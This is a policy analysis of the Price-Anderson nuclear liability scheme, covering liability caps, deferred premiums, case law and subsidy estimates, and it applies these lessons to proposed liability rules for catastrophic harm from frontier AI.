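Operators must show the NRC every year that they could pay their deferred premiums. Under the NRC's rule, *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, acceptable proof includes a bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement, government securities held in escrow, or a certified statement of the company's cash flow. The cash-flow statement is probably the cheapest option for the operator and the weakest for victims, because it describes the company's finances before the accident. An earlier version of the rule required a guarantee of $15 million per reactor, the most an operator could then owe in one year, so the guarantee secured only the first instalment.

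If an operator still fails to pay, the government pays on its behalf. FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements* (2025) reproduces the rule requiring every large operator to sign an agreement to this effect and to reimburse the NRC afterwards. Under eCFR's *Indemnity agreements and liens*, the government gains a lien, a legal claim on all the operator's property, until it recovers the money. Under the same rules, if the NRC decides that the operator can afford to repay and it doesn't do so within 120 days, the NRC moves to suspend its licence for 30 days and can then end it.

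These rules should work well against one stubborn or badly run company, but they work less well if the accident damages the whole industry. Regulators might close every reactor of the same design, or the public might demand that they close all reactors. Every reactor in Japan was offline at one point after Fukushima. After such a shutdown, operators would lose their income in the years when they owed the most, and a lien on a closed reactor might be worth very little. Taxpayers would bear any loss that the lien didn't cover.

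The NRC can also reduce a year's payment if paying in full would cause undue hardship to a company with several reactors, or to its customers. A company with twenty reactors could owe $494 million a year. The company would have to pay the rest later, with interest, but victims or the Treasury would have to wait.

### Above the limit

Suppose the accident causes $50 billion of damage. The two layers pay $16.3 billion, the operator owes nothing more, and $33.7 billion of losses remain uncompensated. The Congressional Research Service says that Congress would have to approve any further payment and that the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

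Under the Price-Anderson Act, Congress "will" review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to provide full and prompt compensation. Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the limit, the President must send Congress an estimate of the uncovered damage, suggestions for raising the money, and at least one plan for paying everyone in full. The suggestions can include a tax on the nuclear industry. A plan counts as approved only if the Senate passes a joint resolution within roughly the next 60 days of its session.

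Congress has set a goal and a deadline, shortened the debate, and kept open the option of making the industry pay. Defenders of the scheme can fairly say that this is more than victims of most disasters get. But Congress hasn't set aside any money, and no victim could sue it for voting down a compensation plan. The strength of the commitment would depend on who was in Congress at the time and what else they had to pay for.

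Operators of large reactors owe nothing above the liability limit, so the government has no damages to pay for them there. The Congressional Research Service's statement that the NRC indemnifies operators against damage awards above the limit is therefore misleading for large reactors. The statute reduces the original $500 million federal indemnity by one dollar for every dollar of private protection above $60 million. The indemnity for large reactors fell to zero once the insurance and the industry layer together reached $560 million. The NRC's standard agreement contains the same formula, and *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the NRC's report to Congress, has a section on reinstating the indemnity.

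People who cite Price-Anderson as a precedent for a standing federal backstop for AI are therefore describing the 1957 law, or the rules that still apply to small reactors. For a large reactor today, the government will lend money against the operators' premiums and cover an operator that defaults, but it has made no binding promise to pay for losses above $16.3 billion.

### Would three meltdowns triple the limit?

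Three reactors at the Fukushima site released radiation. The Congressional Research Service says a similar American accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, made up of $15.8 billion from the industry for each of the three reactors plus $500 million of insurance. This assumes that the law would treat the accident as three separate incidents.

Three meltdowns at one plant after one tsunami would probably count as a single "nuclear incident", so the limit would stay at $16.3 billion. The limit applies to each incident, and the NRC's standard agreement defines an incident to include a "series of occurrences at the location". The eCFR text also combines some releases from reactors under different agreements, if the material escapes over days, weeks or months and contributes to the same damage.

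The higher figure could still apply if a court decided that the failures were unrelated, for example because they happened months apart for different reasons. No court has had to settle this, because no American accident has come near the limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public. A single limit would cover 18 per cent of $90 billion, and three limits would cover 53 per cent. With three limits, the American industry could also owe nearly $500 million per reactor.

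### Three Mile Island and the claims record

The largest American case so far is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to the American Nuclear Society, the insurers' staff reached nearby Harrisburg the next day and opened a claims office on 31 March. The governor had recommended that pregnant women and families with young children living near the plant leave, and the insurers paid their living expenses. By 2 April, the insurers had advanced money to 2,400 people. They eventually paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 evacuation claimants, roughly $380 each, and $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people. They asked families to return any unspent money and received several thousand dollars back.

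The lawsuits took much longer. In 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic harm within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. The last case ended in 2003. The NRC puts the total at about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of insurance then available. This total includes the cost of the litigation, although the Congressional Research Service calls it damage payments. Of the $70 million or so that the insurers had spent by 1997, about $42 million went to settlements and $28 million to expenses.

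The insurers paid people within days, before anyone had established who was at fault, which supports the case for Price-Anderson. In 2021, NRC staff judged that the Act assures significant funds for the public after a nuclear accident.

But the claims from Three Mile Island were small for this scheme. According to the American Nuclear Society, nobody has substantiated any health damage from the accident. Between 1957 and 2018 the pools paid about $522 million on all their nuclear policies, including some that the law doesn't require. That is about 3 per cent of what the scheme is now meant to provide for a single accident. No claim has ever reached the industry layer, so nobody knows whether operators would pay on time, how quickly Congress would approve an advance, or how a court would divide the money if there wasn't enough for everyone.

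The lack of large claims is also weak evidence of how often they will occur. If an accident causing more than $500 million of public damage happened in the American fleet once a century on average, there would still be a 60 per cent chance of seeing none in the fifty years since Congress created the industry layer. The American Nuclear Society reports estimates of off-site economic costs, taken from operators' own risk analyses, that range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The lowest estimate is about 85 times the Three Mile Island total.

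### Small reactors and government contractors

The rules change sharply at 100 megawatts of electrical capacity. The operator of a power reactor below that size needs only $4.5 million to $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's power and the number of people living nearby. The operator pays nothing into the industry layer, and the government indemnifies it for up to $500 million. This scheme has barely changed since 1957, and Congress hasn't adjusted the $560 million total for inflation.

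| | Private insurance | Other operators' money | Promised federal money | Liability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactors | $500 million per site | Up to $15.8 billion | None above the limit | About $16.3 billion |
| Power reactors under 100 megawatts | $4.5 million to $74 million | None | Up to $500 million | About $505 million to $560 million |
| Energy Department contractors | Only if the department requires it | None | $16.6 billion | $16.6 billion |

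These rules can produce odd results. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. According to the Congressional Research Service, one insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, and the government would pay for damage above that up to $560 million. A plant with six reactors of 120 megawatts would fall under the large-reactor rules, and $16.3 billion would be available for damage. Several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts can also count as one if their site produces no more than 1,300 megawatts altogether, so after an accident elsewhere this plant would owe at most $165.9 million, rather than the $995.6 million that six ordinary large reactors would owe.

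The operator of a small reactor pays the government a yearly fee for its indemnity. The statutory rate is $30 for every thousand kilowatts of heat the reactor can produce, or $30,000 for a reactor that can produce 1,000 megawatts of heat.

These rules may soon change. The NRC has been studying whether to require more cover for small reactors. In April 2026 it proposed a faster licensing route for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks, which would also amend the financial protection rules (NRC, 2026). In *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, an insurance broker's account, Rispoli (2026) warns that insurers' limited capacity may hold back new reactors more than their design does. A broker has an interest in saying so, but limited capacity was also a problem for the pools of the 1950s.

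The Department of Energy has a more generous arrangement for contractors at its nuclear sites, who do work such as running and cleaning up former weapons plants. It indemnifies them for their whole liability, up to $16.6 billion for an accident in the United States and $2 billion for one abroad, and can sign these agreements before Congress has appropriated the money. The contractors contribute nothing to victims' compensation unless the department requires them to buy insurance. The department can fine them for breaking safety rules, but a non-profit contractor's fines can't exceed its management fee. Staff who break the rules knowingly and wilfully can face criminal charges.

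The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that this indemnity was cost-effective and had no adequate alternative. The case for it is stronger than for a private power company, because the government chose the work and would otherwise pay for the contractors' insurance through higher prices. A similar argument could apply to an AI company that builds a system for the military at the government's request, but not to one that sells a chatbot to the public.

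### Saving the money or promising it

Congress could have required operators to save the money in advance. If each of the 95 reactors had deposited $158 million, $15 billion would be ready on the day of an accident. Victims wouldn't have to wait for instalments or a vote in Congress. The money would also be available if the accident bankrupted half the industry, and operators that had closed their plants years earlier would still have contributed.

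The main cost of such a fund is that its money might sit unused forever. Suppose the fund earned 4 per cent a year in government bonds, while operators could have earned 8 per cent by investing the money in their business. Operators would lose about $6.3 million a year per reactor, nearly six times the average insurance premium for a site with one reactor. The whole industry would lose $600 million a year. A large fund would also tempt politicians to spend it on something else. And if operators paid in $24.7 million per reactor each year, a new fund would still be almost empty if an accident happened in the second year.

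The main advantage of a promise to pay after an accident is that it costs operators very little until one happens. They also pay only for damage that has occurred. The weakness is that victims depend on companies that may be in serious financial trouble by then.

Operators could combine the two by depositing one year's instalment now and promising the rest. This would put $2.3 billion in the fund and, on the same assumptions, cost about $1 million per reactor a year, roughly the same as the insurance premium. The deposit would cover much of the period when victims most need cash and Congress has not yet acted. A narrower version, raised in testimony to the United States Senate, would require a company taking over a reactor licence to prepay its obligations or hold a reserve for them.

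The case for saving in advance is stronger for AI. If one of 95 equal contributors defaults, the industry layer loses about 1 per cent of its money. With five frontier developers, one default would lose 20 per cent, and the developer most likely to default is the one that caused the disaster. The government's remedies would also be weaker. If regulators let a reactor run, it can earn money for decades to pay off a debt. After a catastrophe, an AI developer could lose its customers and staff within weeks, and a lien on its model would be worth almost nothing if nobody dared to use it.

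## Capping what the responsible party can owe

A liability cap, such as the $16.3 billion limit for large American reactors, applies however large the harm and however rich the responsible party. Other rules also affect how much victims can collect, and people often confuse them with caps:

- A minimum insurance requirement sets how much money must be available. The company can owe more than that, so victims can pursue its own assets once the insurance runs out.
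- Bankruptcy limits what victims can collect in practice. The company still owes the full amount but can't pay it.
- Immunity means that the company owes nothing, even if it could easily pay.

The table shows what victims would collect after a $50 billion accident if all their claims succeeded. It compares a company that has $10 billion of its own with one that has $300 billion, and assumes the accident doesn't reduce those assets.

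| Rule | Company with $10 billion | Company with $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no compulsory insurance | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| No cap, $2.5 billion of compulsory insurance | $12.5 billion | $50 billion |
| $20 billion cap, no compulsory insurance | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| $20 billion cap, $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing |

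A $20 billion cap with full insurance doubles what the smaller company's victims would receive with no cap or insurance, but the larger company's victims receive $30 billion less. A cap without insurance never gives victims more money.

### What different countries set

The revised Paris Convention lets countries cap an operator's liability at €700 million or more per accident, with lower minimums for transport and low-risk sites. The minimum in the revised Vienna Convention is 300 million SDRs, roughly $400 million. Many countries stay close to these minimums. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists France, Italy and Norway at €700 million, and Poland and Ghana at 300 million SDRs.

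The original Vienna Convention allowed a cap as low as $5 million, but it defined those dollars by the 1963 gold price of $35 an ounce. That makes the minimum about 143,000 ounces of gold, or about $570 million at $4,000 an ounce. The Philippines' limit is a flat $5 million. Mexico's was 100 million pesos, a few million dollars, when the agency last updated it in 2017.

| Country | Most that can be owed for one accident | Security required |
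|---|---|---|
| United States | About $16.3 billion | $500 million of insurance, plus all operators' promised contributions |
| United Kingdom | €1.1 billion, rising to €1.2 billion in 2027 | The same amount |
| France | €700 million | The same amount |
| Canada | C$1 billion | The same amount |
| Germany | No limit | €2.5 billion |
| Switzerland | No limit | €1.2 billion |
| Japan | No limit | 120 billion yen |

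The American limit is roughly twenty times the Paris minimum, mainly because of the industry layer. Finland does not limit liability for damage inside the country, but caps it at €1.2 billion for damage abroad.

Germany has combined unlimited liability with a fixed amount of required security. The European Nuclear Society's *Financial security* explains that the operator of a large reactor had to show €2.5 billion of cover, from insurance or another party's guarantee, and remained liable for everything above it. German insurers don't cover grave natural disasters. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2024), the state provides up to €2.5 billion for liabilities that the operator's security doesn't cover, and can reclaim the money from the operator in certain cases.

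### Is a cap necessary?

An insurer can limit its own loss by writing a maximum into the policy, even if the law doesn't cap what the operator can owe. American Nuclear Insurers would still owe at most $500 million if Congress abolished the $16.3 billion limit, and insurers in Japan and Switzerland sell fixed amounts of cover to operators whose liability has no limit. Supporters of a cap argue that it makes the risk insurable, but it is essential for that only if the law makes companies insure everything they could owe.

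The amount that insurers will cover isn't fixed. When Britain planned to raise its operators' limit from £140 million to €1.2 billion, roughly a sevenfold increase, the UK government asked the industry what the extra insurance would cost. The estimates ranged from two to ten times the existing cost and averaged 7.5 times. These were forecasts from companies that would have to pay for the insurance, but they imply that the extra cover could be bought.

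The argument about investment is stronger. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so a cap does little for a company whose only asset is one reactor. A cap matters much more to a large utility or manufacturer that could lose several profitable businesses to one accident. General Electric was in that position in 1957, though channelling could have protected it as a supplier without capping what the operator owed.

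Several countries with unlimited liability are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that nobody would invest without a cap, because of when they abolished their caps. West Germany did so in 1985, after construction had begun on its last reactors, and Switzerland in 1983, when its newest plant was almost finished. Their operators kept running the plants, but an operator needs less confidence to keep a reactor it has already paid for than to order a new one.

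Japan is a better test. It has had unlimited liability since 1961, and private utilities built most of its more than fifty reactors. However, the same law provided for government help if an operator's liability exceeded its financial security, so investors could reasonably expect the state to step in. Japan's experience shows that private companies will build reactors without a formal cap when they have some prospect of public support, but not whether they would do so without that prospect. A cap also may not be enough, since foreign suppliers stayed away from India despite its 15 billion rupee limit on operator liability.

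A country can require guaranteed money for victims without capping liability. German victims could count on €2.5 billion and still claim the operator's other assets. This weakens supporters' further argument that a cap gives victims certainty in exchange for the right to unlimited damages, since the certainty comes from the guaranteed money.

The best reply is that American operators might have fought the industry layer much harder if their own liability had stayed unlimited. On this view, the cap secured the industry's cooperation, and victims are better off as long as the guaranteed sum is more than they could have collected from the operator alone.

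### The Duke Power case

The US Supreme Court considered this exchange in 1978. The utility Duke Power was building two nuclear plants, McGuire in North Carolina and Catawba in South Carolina. In 1973, forty nearby residents, an environmental group and a labour organisation asked a federal court to declare the Price-Anderson Act unconstitutional.

The challengers won at first. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarises the March 1977 ruling that the cap violated the rights to due process and equal protection. The judge concluded that the $560 million limit was not rationally related to the possible losses, that it encouraged irresponsibility, and that victims received nothing in return for it. It also left the few people injured in an accident to bear the losses, while society as a whole enjoyed the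 benefits of nuclear power. *Accidents and Bookies*, a law journal's comment on the ruling, cites a government-sponsored forecast that a major accident at a fairly small reactor would cause $1.7 billion in damage, of which the cap would have covered about a third.

To bring the case, the residents had to show that the Act harmed them. They argued that Duke wouldn't have built the plants without it, and the courts agreed, relying heavily on what company officials had told Congress in the 1950s and in 1975. This finding helped the residents get into court, but it also gave Congress a rational reason for the cap. The case is weak evidence that the industry needed a cap, because the residents had to rely on the industry's own testimony and neither side disputed that limiting liability encouraged investment.

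In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Six justices upheld the Act. The other three agreed with the outcome but thought the Court should not have decided the constitutional question.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation. The residents therefore had to prove that Congress had acted arbitrarily and irrationally, a very hard test to meet. Burger admitted that $560 million was arbitrary, but said any other figure would be too, because nobody could estimate the losses well. He added that an accident exceeding the limit was extremely unlikely and that Congress had promised to act if one happened. He also rejected the claim that the cap encouraged irresponsibility, because the licensing process was as strict as before and an accident could still bankrupt the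 utility.

The court compared the Act with what victims could realistically have won without it. They would have had to prove fault in long lawsuits against a utility or manufacturer that might soon run out of money. The Act gave them a $560 million fund, then made up of $140 million of insurance, $315 million from reactor owners and $105 million from the government. It also removed the need to prove fault after a serious accident. The court called this package, together with Congress's promise, a "fair and reasonable substitute" for the old right to sue.

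The court therefore relied heavily on the promise to help justify both the amount of the cap and the fairness of the exchange, even though no victim could enforce it. *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a legal analysis published soon afterwards, pointed out that Congress had specified neither the amount of extra compensation nor how firmly it was committed to providing it. After an accident that caused many billions of dollars of damage, victims might receive ten cents on the dollar or less. The court's reasoning is more convincing about the fund and the easier proof, which victims could enforce.

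The ruling left open whether the Constitution requires any substitute when a legislature limits the right to sue, and whether accident victims could claim that the government had taken their property without just compensation. The fact that a law is constitutional also doesn't mean it is a good deal for victims.

### The Illinois immunity bill

Illinois considered limiting AI developers' liability with no such exchange. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would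 be a crime if a person did it.

The developer would owe nothing for such harm if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report. It could also qualify by accepting certain European Union requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, provided it had a similar protocol. The bill required no insurance or compensation fund.

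This immunity worked in almost the opposite way to a cap. Suppose a careless developer's model acts on its own and causes $900 million of property damage. Victims could sue for the full amount under ordinary law. If the damage reached $1 billion, a developer that met the conditions would owe nothing, so it might argue in court that the losses were larger than the victims claimed.

Under the bill, a developer would write its own safety protocol. The bill listed subjects to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but set no standard of safety. This weakens the case a defender could argue, that testing and disclosure prevent disasters while lawsuits only follow them, and that a developer with sensible safeguards shouldn't face ruin because of a terrorist's crime. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who thought the bill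 offered "near total protection" in return for "a very weak requirement". Anat Lior, another law professor, told Munis that intent and recklessness are unusual tests for highly dangerous activities, where liability often doesn't depend on fault.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In May, OpenAI changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report of OpenAI's written testimony to the Illinois Senate, in which the company said "we do not support the liability safe harbor". OpenAI said it had supported the bill for other reasons and had been silent on that provision.

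The bill never left committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes it as a transparency and safety-reporting law that requires independent audits.

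### Federal proposals

Congress has not settled who would pay for an AI catastrophe. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

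In September, senators from both parties discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The plan would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that under one version, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether a victim could sue over a breach. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

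In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The press coverage of these proposals mentions no cap, compulsory insurance or compensation fund.

Overriding state law could still greatly limit liability, because most American injury law is state law. The ARCH bill, for example, classes the development, training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. If a state passed it, a developer could plausibly argue that the House draft would block it for "targeting the development of AI models." If Congress removed state claims without creating a federal one, developers would have something close to immunity, even if Congress never explicitly granted it.

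### No cap or a high cap?

The ARCH bill doesn't cap damages, but it also doesn't require insurance or a fund. In the earlier example, victims could therefore win the whole $50 billion but collect only $10 billion from the smaller company. A developer might also keep its valuable assets in a separate company. The bill from the Future of Life Institute addresses part of this problem by making a parent company liable if it has day-to-day managerial authority over how the models are built or released. It doesn't make passive investors or lenders liable.

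Trout supports a cap if it is well above what the liable companies could be expected to pay themselves and if they must carry insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a higher cap backed by insurance would let victims collect more than they could today. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that society has an interest in keeping them affordable because frontier AI could bring wide benefits. The paper also suggests that a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies do without making them more careful.

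This works well for a developer with $10 billion, but less well for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions of dollars. Even if the parent's value fell by 90 per cent after a catastrophe, victims might be able to collect more than $200 billion from it. A cap at that level would protect Google's shareholders at the victims' expense, while a cap well above what Google could pay would be far higher than Trout considers useful.

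Insurers would also have to be willing to sell enough cover. After almost seventy years, the American nuclear pool sells $500 million of cover per site. A fully insured cap of $200 billion would need 400 times as much, for a technology with no record of catastrophic losses. If insurers would sell only $2 billion, lawmakers could require that much and leave the developer liable for the rest, as Germany does with reactors. They could also lower the cap to $2 billion, but victims would then lose most of the compensation a rich developer could have paid.

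### What would be a fair exchange?

A cap takes away the right to recover damages above it, including from people who may never have heard of the company that harms them. In return, they should at least be guaranteed more money than they could expect to collect without the cap. This favors a cap that rises with the developer's resources, or compulsory insurance with no cap. The money must also be safe if the developer goes bankrupt, because the worst accidents are the most likely to bankrupt it.

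Victims should also have less to prove. Under both Trout's proposal and the ARCH bill, they would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to show that a particular model caused the harm. The law could reasonably require a developer that wants a cap to keep records of how people use its models and to give those records to claimants after a disaster. If the developer destroyed them, the court could presume that its model was involved.

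AI proposals are more likely to leave out inspection than any other part of the nuclear bargain. Burger could dismiss the worry about irresponsibility partly because every reactor needed a licence. Trout describes how nuclear insurers also send engineers to inspect plants. A developer whose liability is capped without outside inspection gets the benefit of the nuclear model without one of its main safeguards. Lawmakers could also write the cap so that a developer would lose it for hiding dangerous test results.

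Giving the people at risk a say is harder. Property owners near McGuire could at least challenge the plant's construction permit, although they lost. The people an AI model might harm could live anywhere. One practical substitute is an expiry date that forces legislators to reconsider the bargain in public. Price-Anderson was originally due to expire after ten years, and according to *Judges as Statesmen*, its supporters hoped the industry wouldn't need the cap for longer. Congress has kept renewing it, most recently for more than forty years.

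## Measuring the public subsidy in a liability cap

Economists usually measure the implicit subsidy in a liability cap as the average yearly loss above the cap. To find it, take each possible accident, subtract the cap from the damage it would do, and multiply the remainder by the accident's yearly probability. Then add up the results:

Subsidy per year = Σ pᵢ × max(Lᵢ − C, 0)

Here pᵢ is the yearly probability of accident i, Lᵢ is the loss it would cause, and C is the cap. An accident that costs less than the cap adds nothing to the subsidy.

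Suppose a large American reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and no other accident could exceed the $16.3 billion that insurers and reactor owners would pay. The loss above the cap is $83.7 billion, so the expected subsidy is $837,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy is about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

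Other assumptions give very different subsidies per reactor-year:

| Loss | 1-in-10,000 chance | 1-in-100,000 chance | 1-in-1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $370,000 | $37,000 | $3,700 |
| $50 billion | $3.4 million | $337,000 | $33,700 |
| $100 billion | $8.4 million | $837,000 | $83,700 |
| $500 billion | $48.4 million | $4.8 million | $484,000 |

The subsidy is proportional to the probability of the loss, but it increases by a factor of 2.5 when the loss doubles from $50 billion to $100 billion, because liability stays capped at $16.3 billion.

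Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, points out that the American pool is worth less than its face value because it is paid in instalments. If the delay reduces the value of the $16.3 billion pool to $14 billion, the subsidy rises by 3 per cent for a $100 billion accident and by about 60 per cent for a $20 billion accident.

### How much of the subsidy comes from the cap?

Even without a cap, a company can pay only as much as its assets and insurance cover. Suppose Congress repealed both the cap and the industry layer, and the operator in the example had $60 billion in assets and insurance. Victims could collect $60 billion of their $100 billion, which is $43.7 billion more than the cap allows. The cap therefore accounts for $437,000 of the $837,000 yearly subsidy. The other $400,000 comes from limited liability, the rule in company law that shareholders can't lose more than they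 have invested.

If the operator had only $10 billion, the whole $837,000 would come from limited liability. Repeal would then leave victims $6.3 billion worse off, because they would lose the other reactor owners' contributions. This may be common. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, summarises research by the Stanford economist Geoffrey Rothwell and says many nuclear companies were worth less than the limit.

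Countries without liability caps show the effect of shareholders' limited liability on its own. *Evaluating policies to attain the optimal exposure to nuclear risk* (Eberl and Jus) lists the 2011 equity (assets minus debts) of several companies, including €39.6 billion for E.ON and €6.4 billion for EnBW. Both faced unlimited liability in Germany, but victims of a €40 billion accident could have collected about six times as much from E.ON as from EnBW.

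Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, also had no cap. *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (Ramseyer 2012) puts its stock market value at about $40 billion in January 2011. Eberl and Jus cite an estimate of up to $250 billion for the cost of the accident. Even if TEPCO had kept its full market value, it could have paid only 16 per cent of that amount, and the Japanese government provided financial help.

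Most published estimates of the "Price-Anderson subsidy" mix the two sources. They compare existing law with a world in which operators insure against every possible loss. Abolishing the cap wouldn't create that world unless Congress also required the insurance and someone agreed to sell it.

### Estimates based on insurance premiums

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the first formal estimate of the subsidy. There had been far too few accidents to plot the probability of accidents of every size, so they assumed a standard curve, the log-logistic, and fitted it to two figures. The first was the premium for the first $160 million of insurance, which implied an expected payout of about $280,000 a year. The second was the NRC's estimate that the chance of a worst-case loss, with damage of $10 billion or more, was about 8 in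 10 million a year.

The part of the curve above the cap represents the subsidy, which was $60 million per reactor-year under the $560 million limit and $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* mistakenly assumed that the insurance policy paid only for accidents with total damage below $160 million, when it actually paid the first $160 million of any accident. Small accidents then had to account for the whole premium, which distorted the curve. In a comment on the paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that the mistake had inflated the subsidy estimate by a factor of four to ten. Their corrected figures were $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

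Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, also estimate the subsidy to a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, when Canada's cap was C$75 million. They tried five worst-case losses and two probabilities. The subsidy ranged from C$670,000 a year with a worst case of C$1 billion to C$208 million a year with a worst case of C$100 billion. Oddly, making the worst accident ten times more likely usually raised the subsidy by less than 30 per cent.

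The larger Canadian figures are hard to believe. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing C$100 billion is an expected loss of C$100,000 a year, but the fitted curve gives C$115 million. The insurance premium implies that an accident costing more than C$75 million could happen at most once in about 860 years at each reactor. For the expected loss to reach C$115 million at that rate, either nearly all of those accidents would have to cost close to C$100 billion, or the very worst would have to cost tens of trillions.

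Anthony Heyes acknowledged the weakness of this work in the magazine Regulation (2002). The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds and has set the premium to match. Heyes wrote that "no such person exists" and called both estimates unreliable at best. His own guess ranged from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The top of that range can't be right as an average loss. At 30 cents, the subsidy would be about $2.4 billion a year for a typical reactor. For losses to average that much, the 103 American reactors of the time would have needed to have more than two $100 billion disasters a year between them.

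### Estimates based on accident studies

The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 *Results and Implications of the Analysis* put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. It used the NRC's accident probabilities for the Surry plant in Virginia and estimated injuries and property damage from a government study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia, counting $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. Even if the subsidy were ten times larger, it would add only about 1 per cent to the cost of electricity.

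The office describes an accident that costs about $500 billion and happens three times in 100 million years. Those inputs give $15,000 a year, not the office's answer of $600,000. Getting $600,000 requires a probability of about one in 830,000 a year, which is close to the one-in-a-million limits that the office quotes from the NRC, so the printed probability may be wrong. Either figure is small compared with the cost of running a reactor.

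The highest estimate came from Germany, a few weeks after Fukushima. Günther, Karau and colleagues (2011), in *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*, put the damage from a nuclear disaster at €6,090 billion, more than twice Germany's annual output at the time. They calculated a premium of €19.5 billion a year for each plant if the money had to be available over 100 years. This would have raised the price of nuclear electricity by up to €2.36 per kilowatt-hour.

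The €19.5 billion premium is calculated as if a disaster were certain to happen. Paid every year for a century at 2 per cent interest, it grows to €6,090 billion, the full cost of the disaster, so it isn't the average yearly loss. If the same disaster had a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be €61 million a year, which is still high but less than a 300th of the premium.

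At the other extreme, Hato Schmeiser of the University of St. Gallen calculated in a March 2026 study that theoretical premiums for new Swiss reactors would be 0.000009 to 0.00009 centimes per kilowatt-hour (economiesuisse, *Study shows in figures for the first time*, 2026). The premium for a 1,000-megawatt reactor would be about 700 to 7,000 francs a year. If an accident caused 100 billion francs of damage, the higher premium would imply one accident per reactor about every 14 million years. The result depends almost entirely on expert estimates that severe accidents are 100 times less likely at these reactors than at the existing Swiss plants when they were first built.

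| Estimate | Main basis | Yearly amount per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Insurance premiums and a worst-case probability | $60 million, then $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, United States | The same method, corrected | $13.3 million, then $2.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, Canada | The same method with ten scenarios | C$670,000 to C$208 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | Government accident studies | $600,000 |
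| Günther and colleagues | Saving the full cost of a disaster over 100 years | €19.5 billion |
| economiesuisse | Expert estimates for new reactors | About 700 to 7,000 francs |

Germany's renewable energy federation paid for the highest estimate, and economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, commissioned the lowest. But most of the spread comes from what the researchers calculated, which cap they assumed, and how they treated accidents that have never happened. Attitudes to risk also affect the estimates. *The external costs of nucleair power*, a report by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, puts the uninsured risk at several million euros per plant each year, or possibly dozens of times more after allowing for people's dislike of catastrophic losses.

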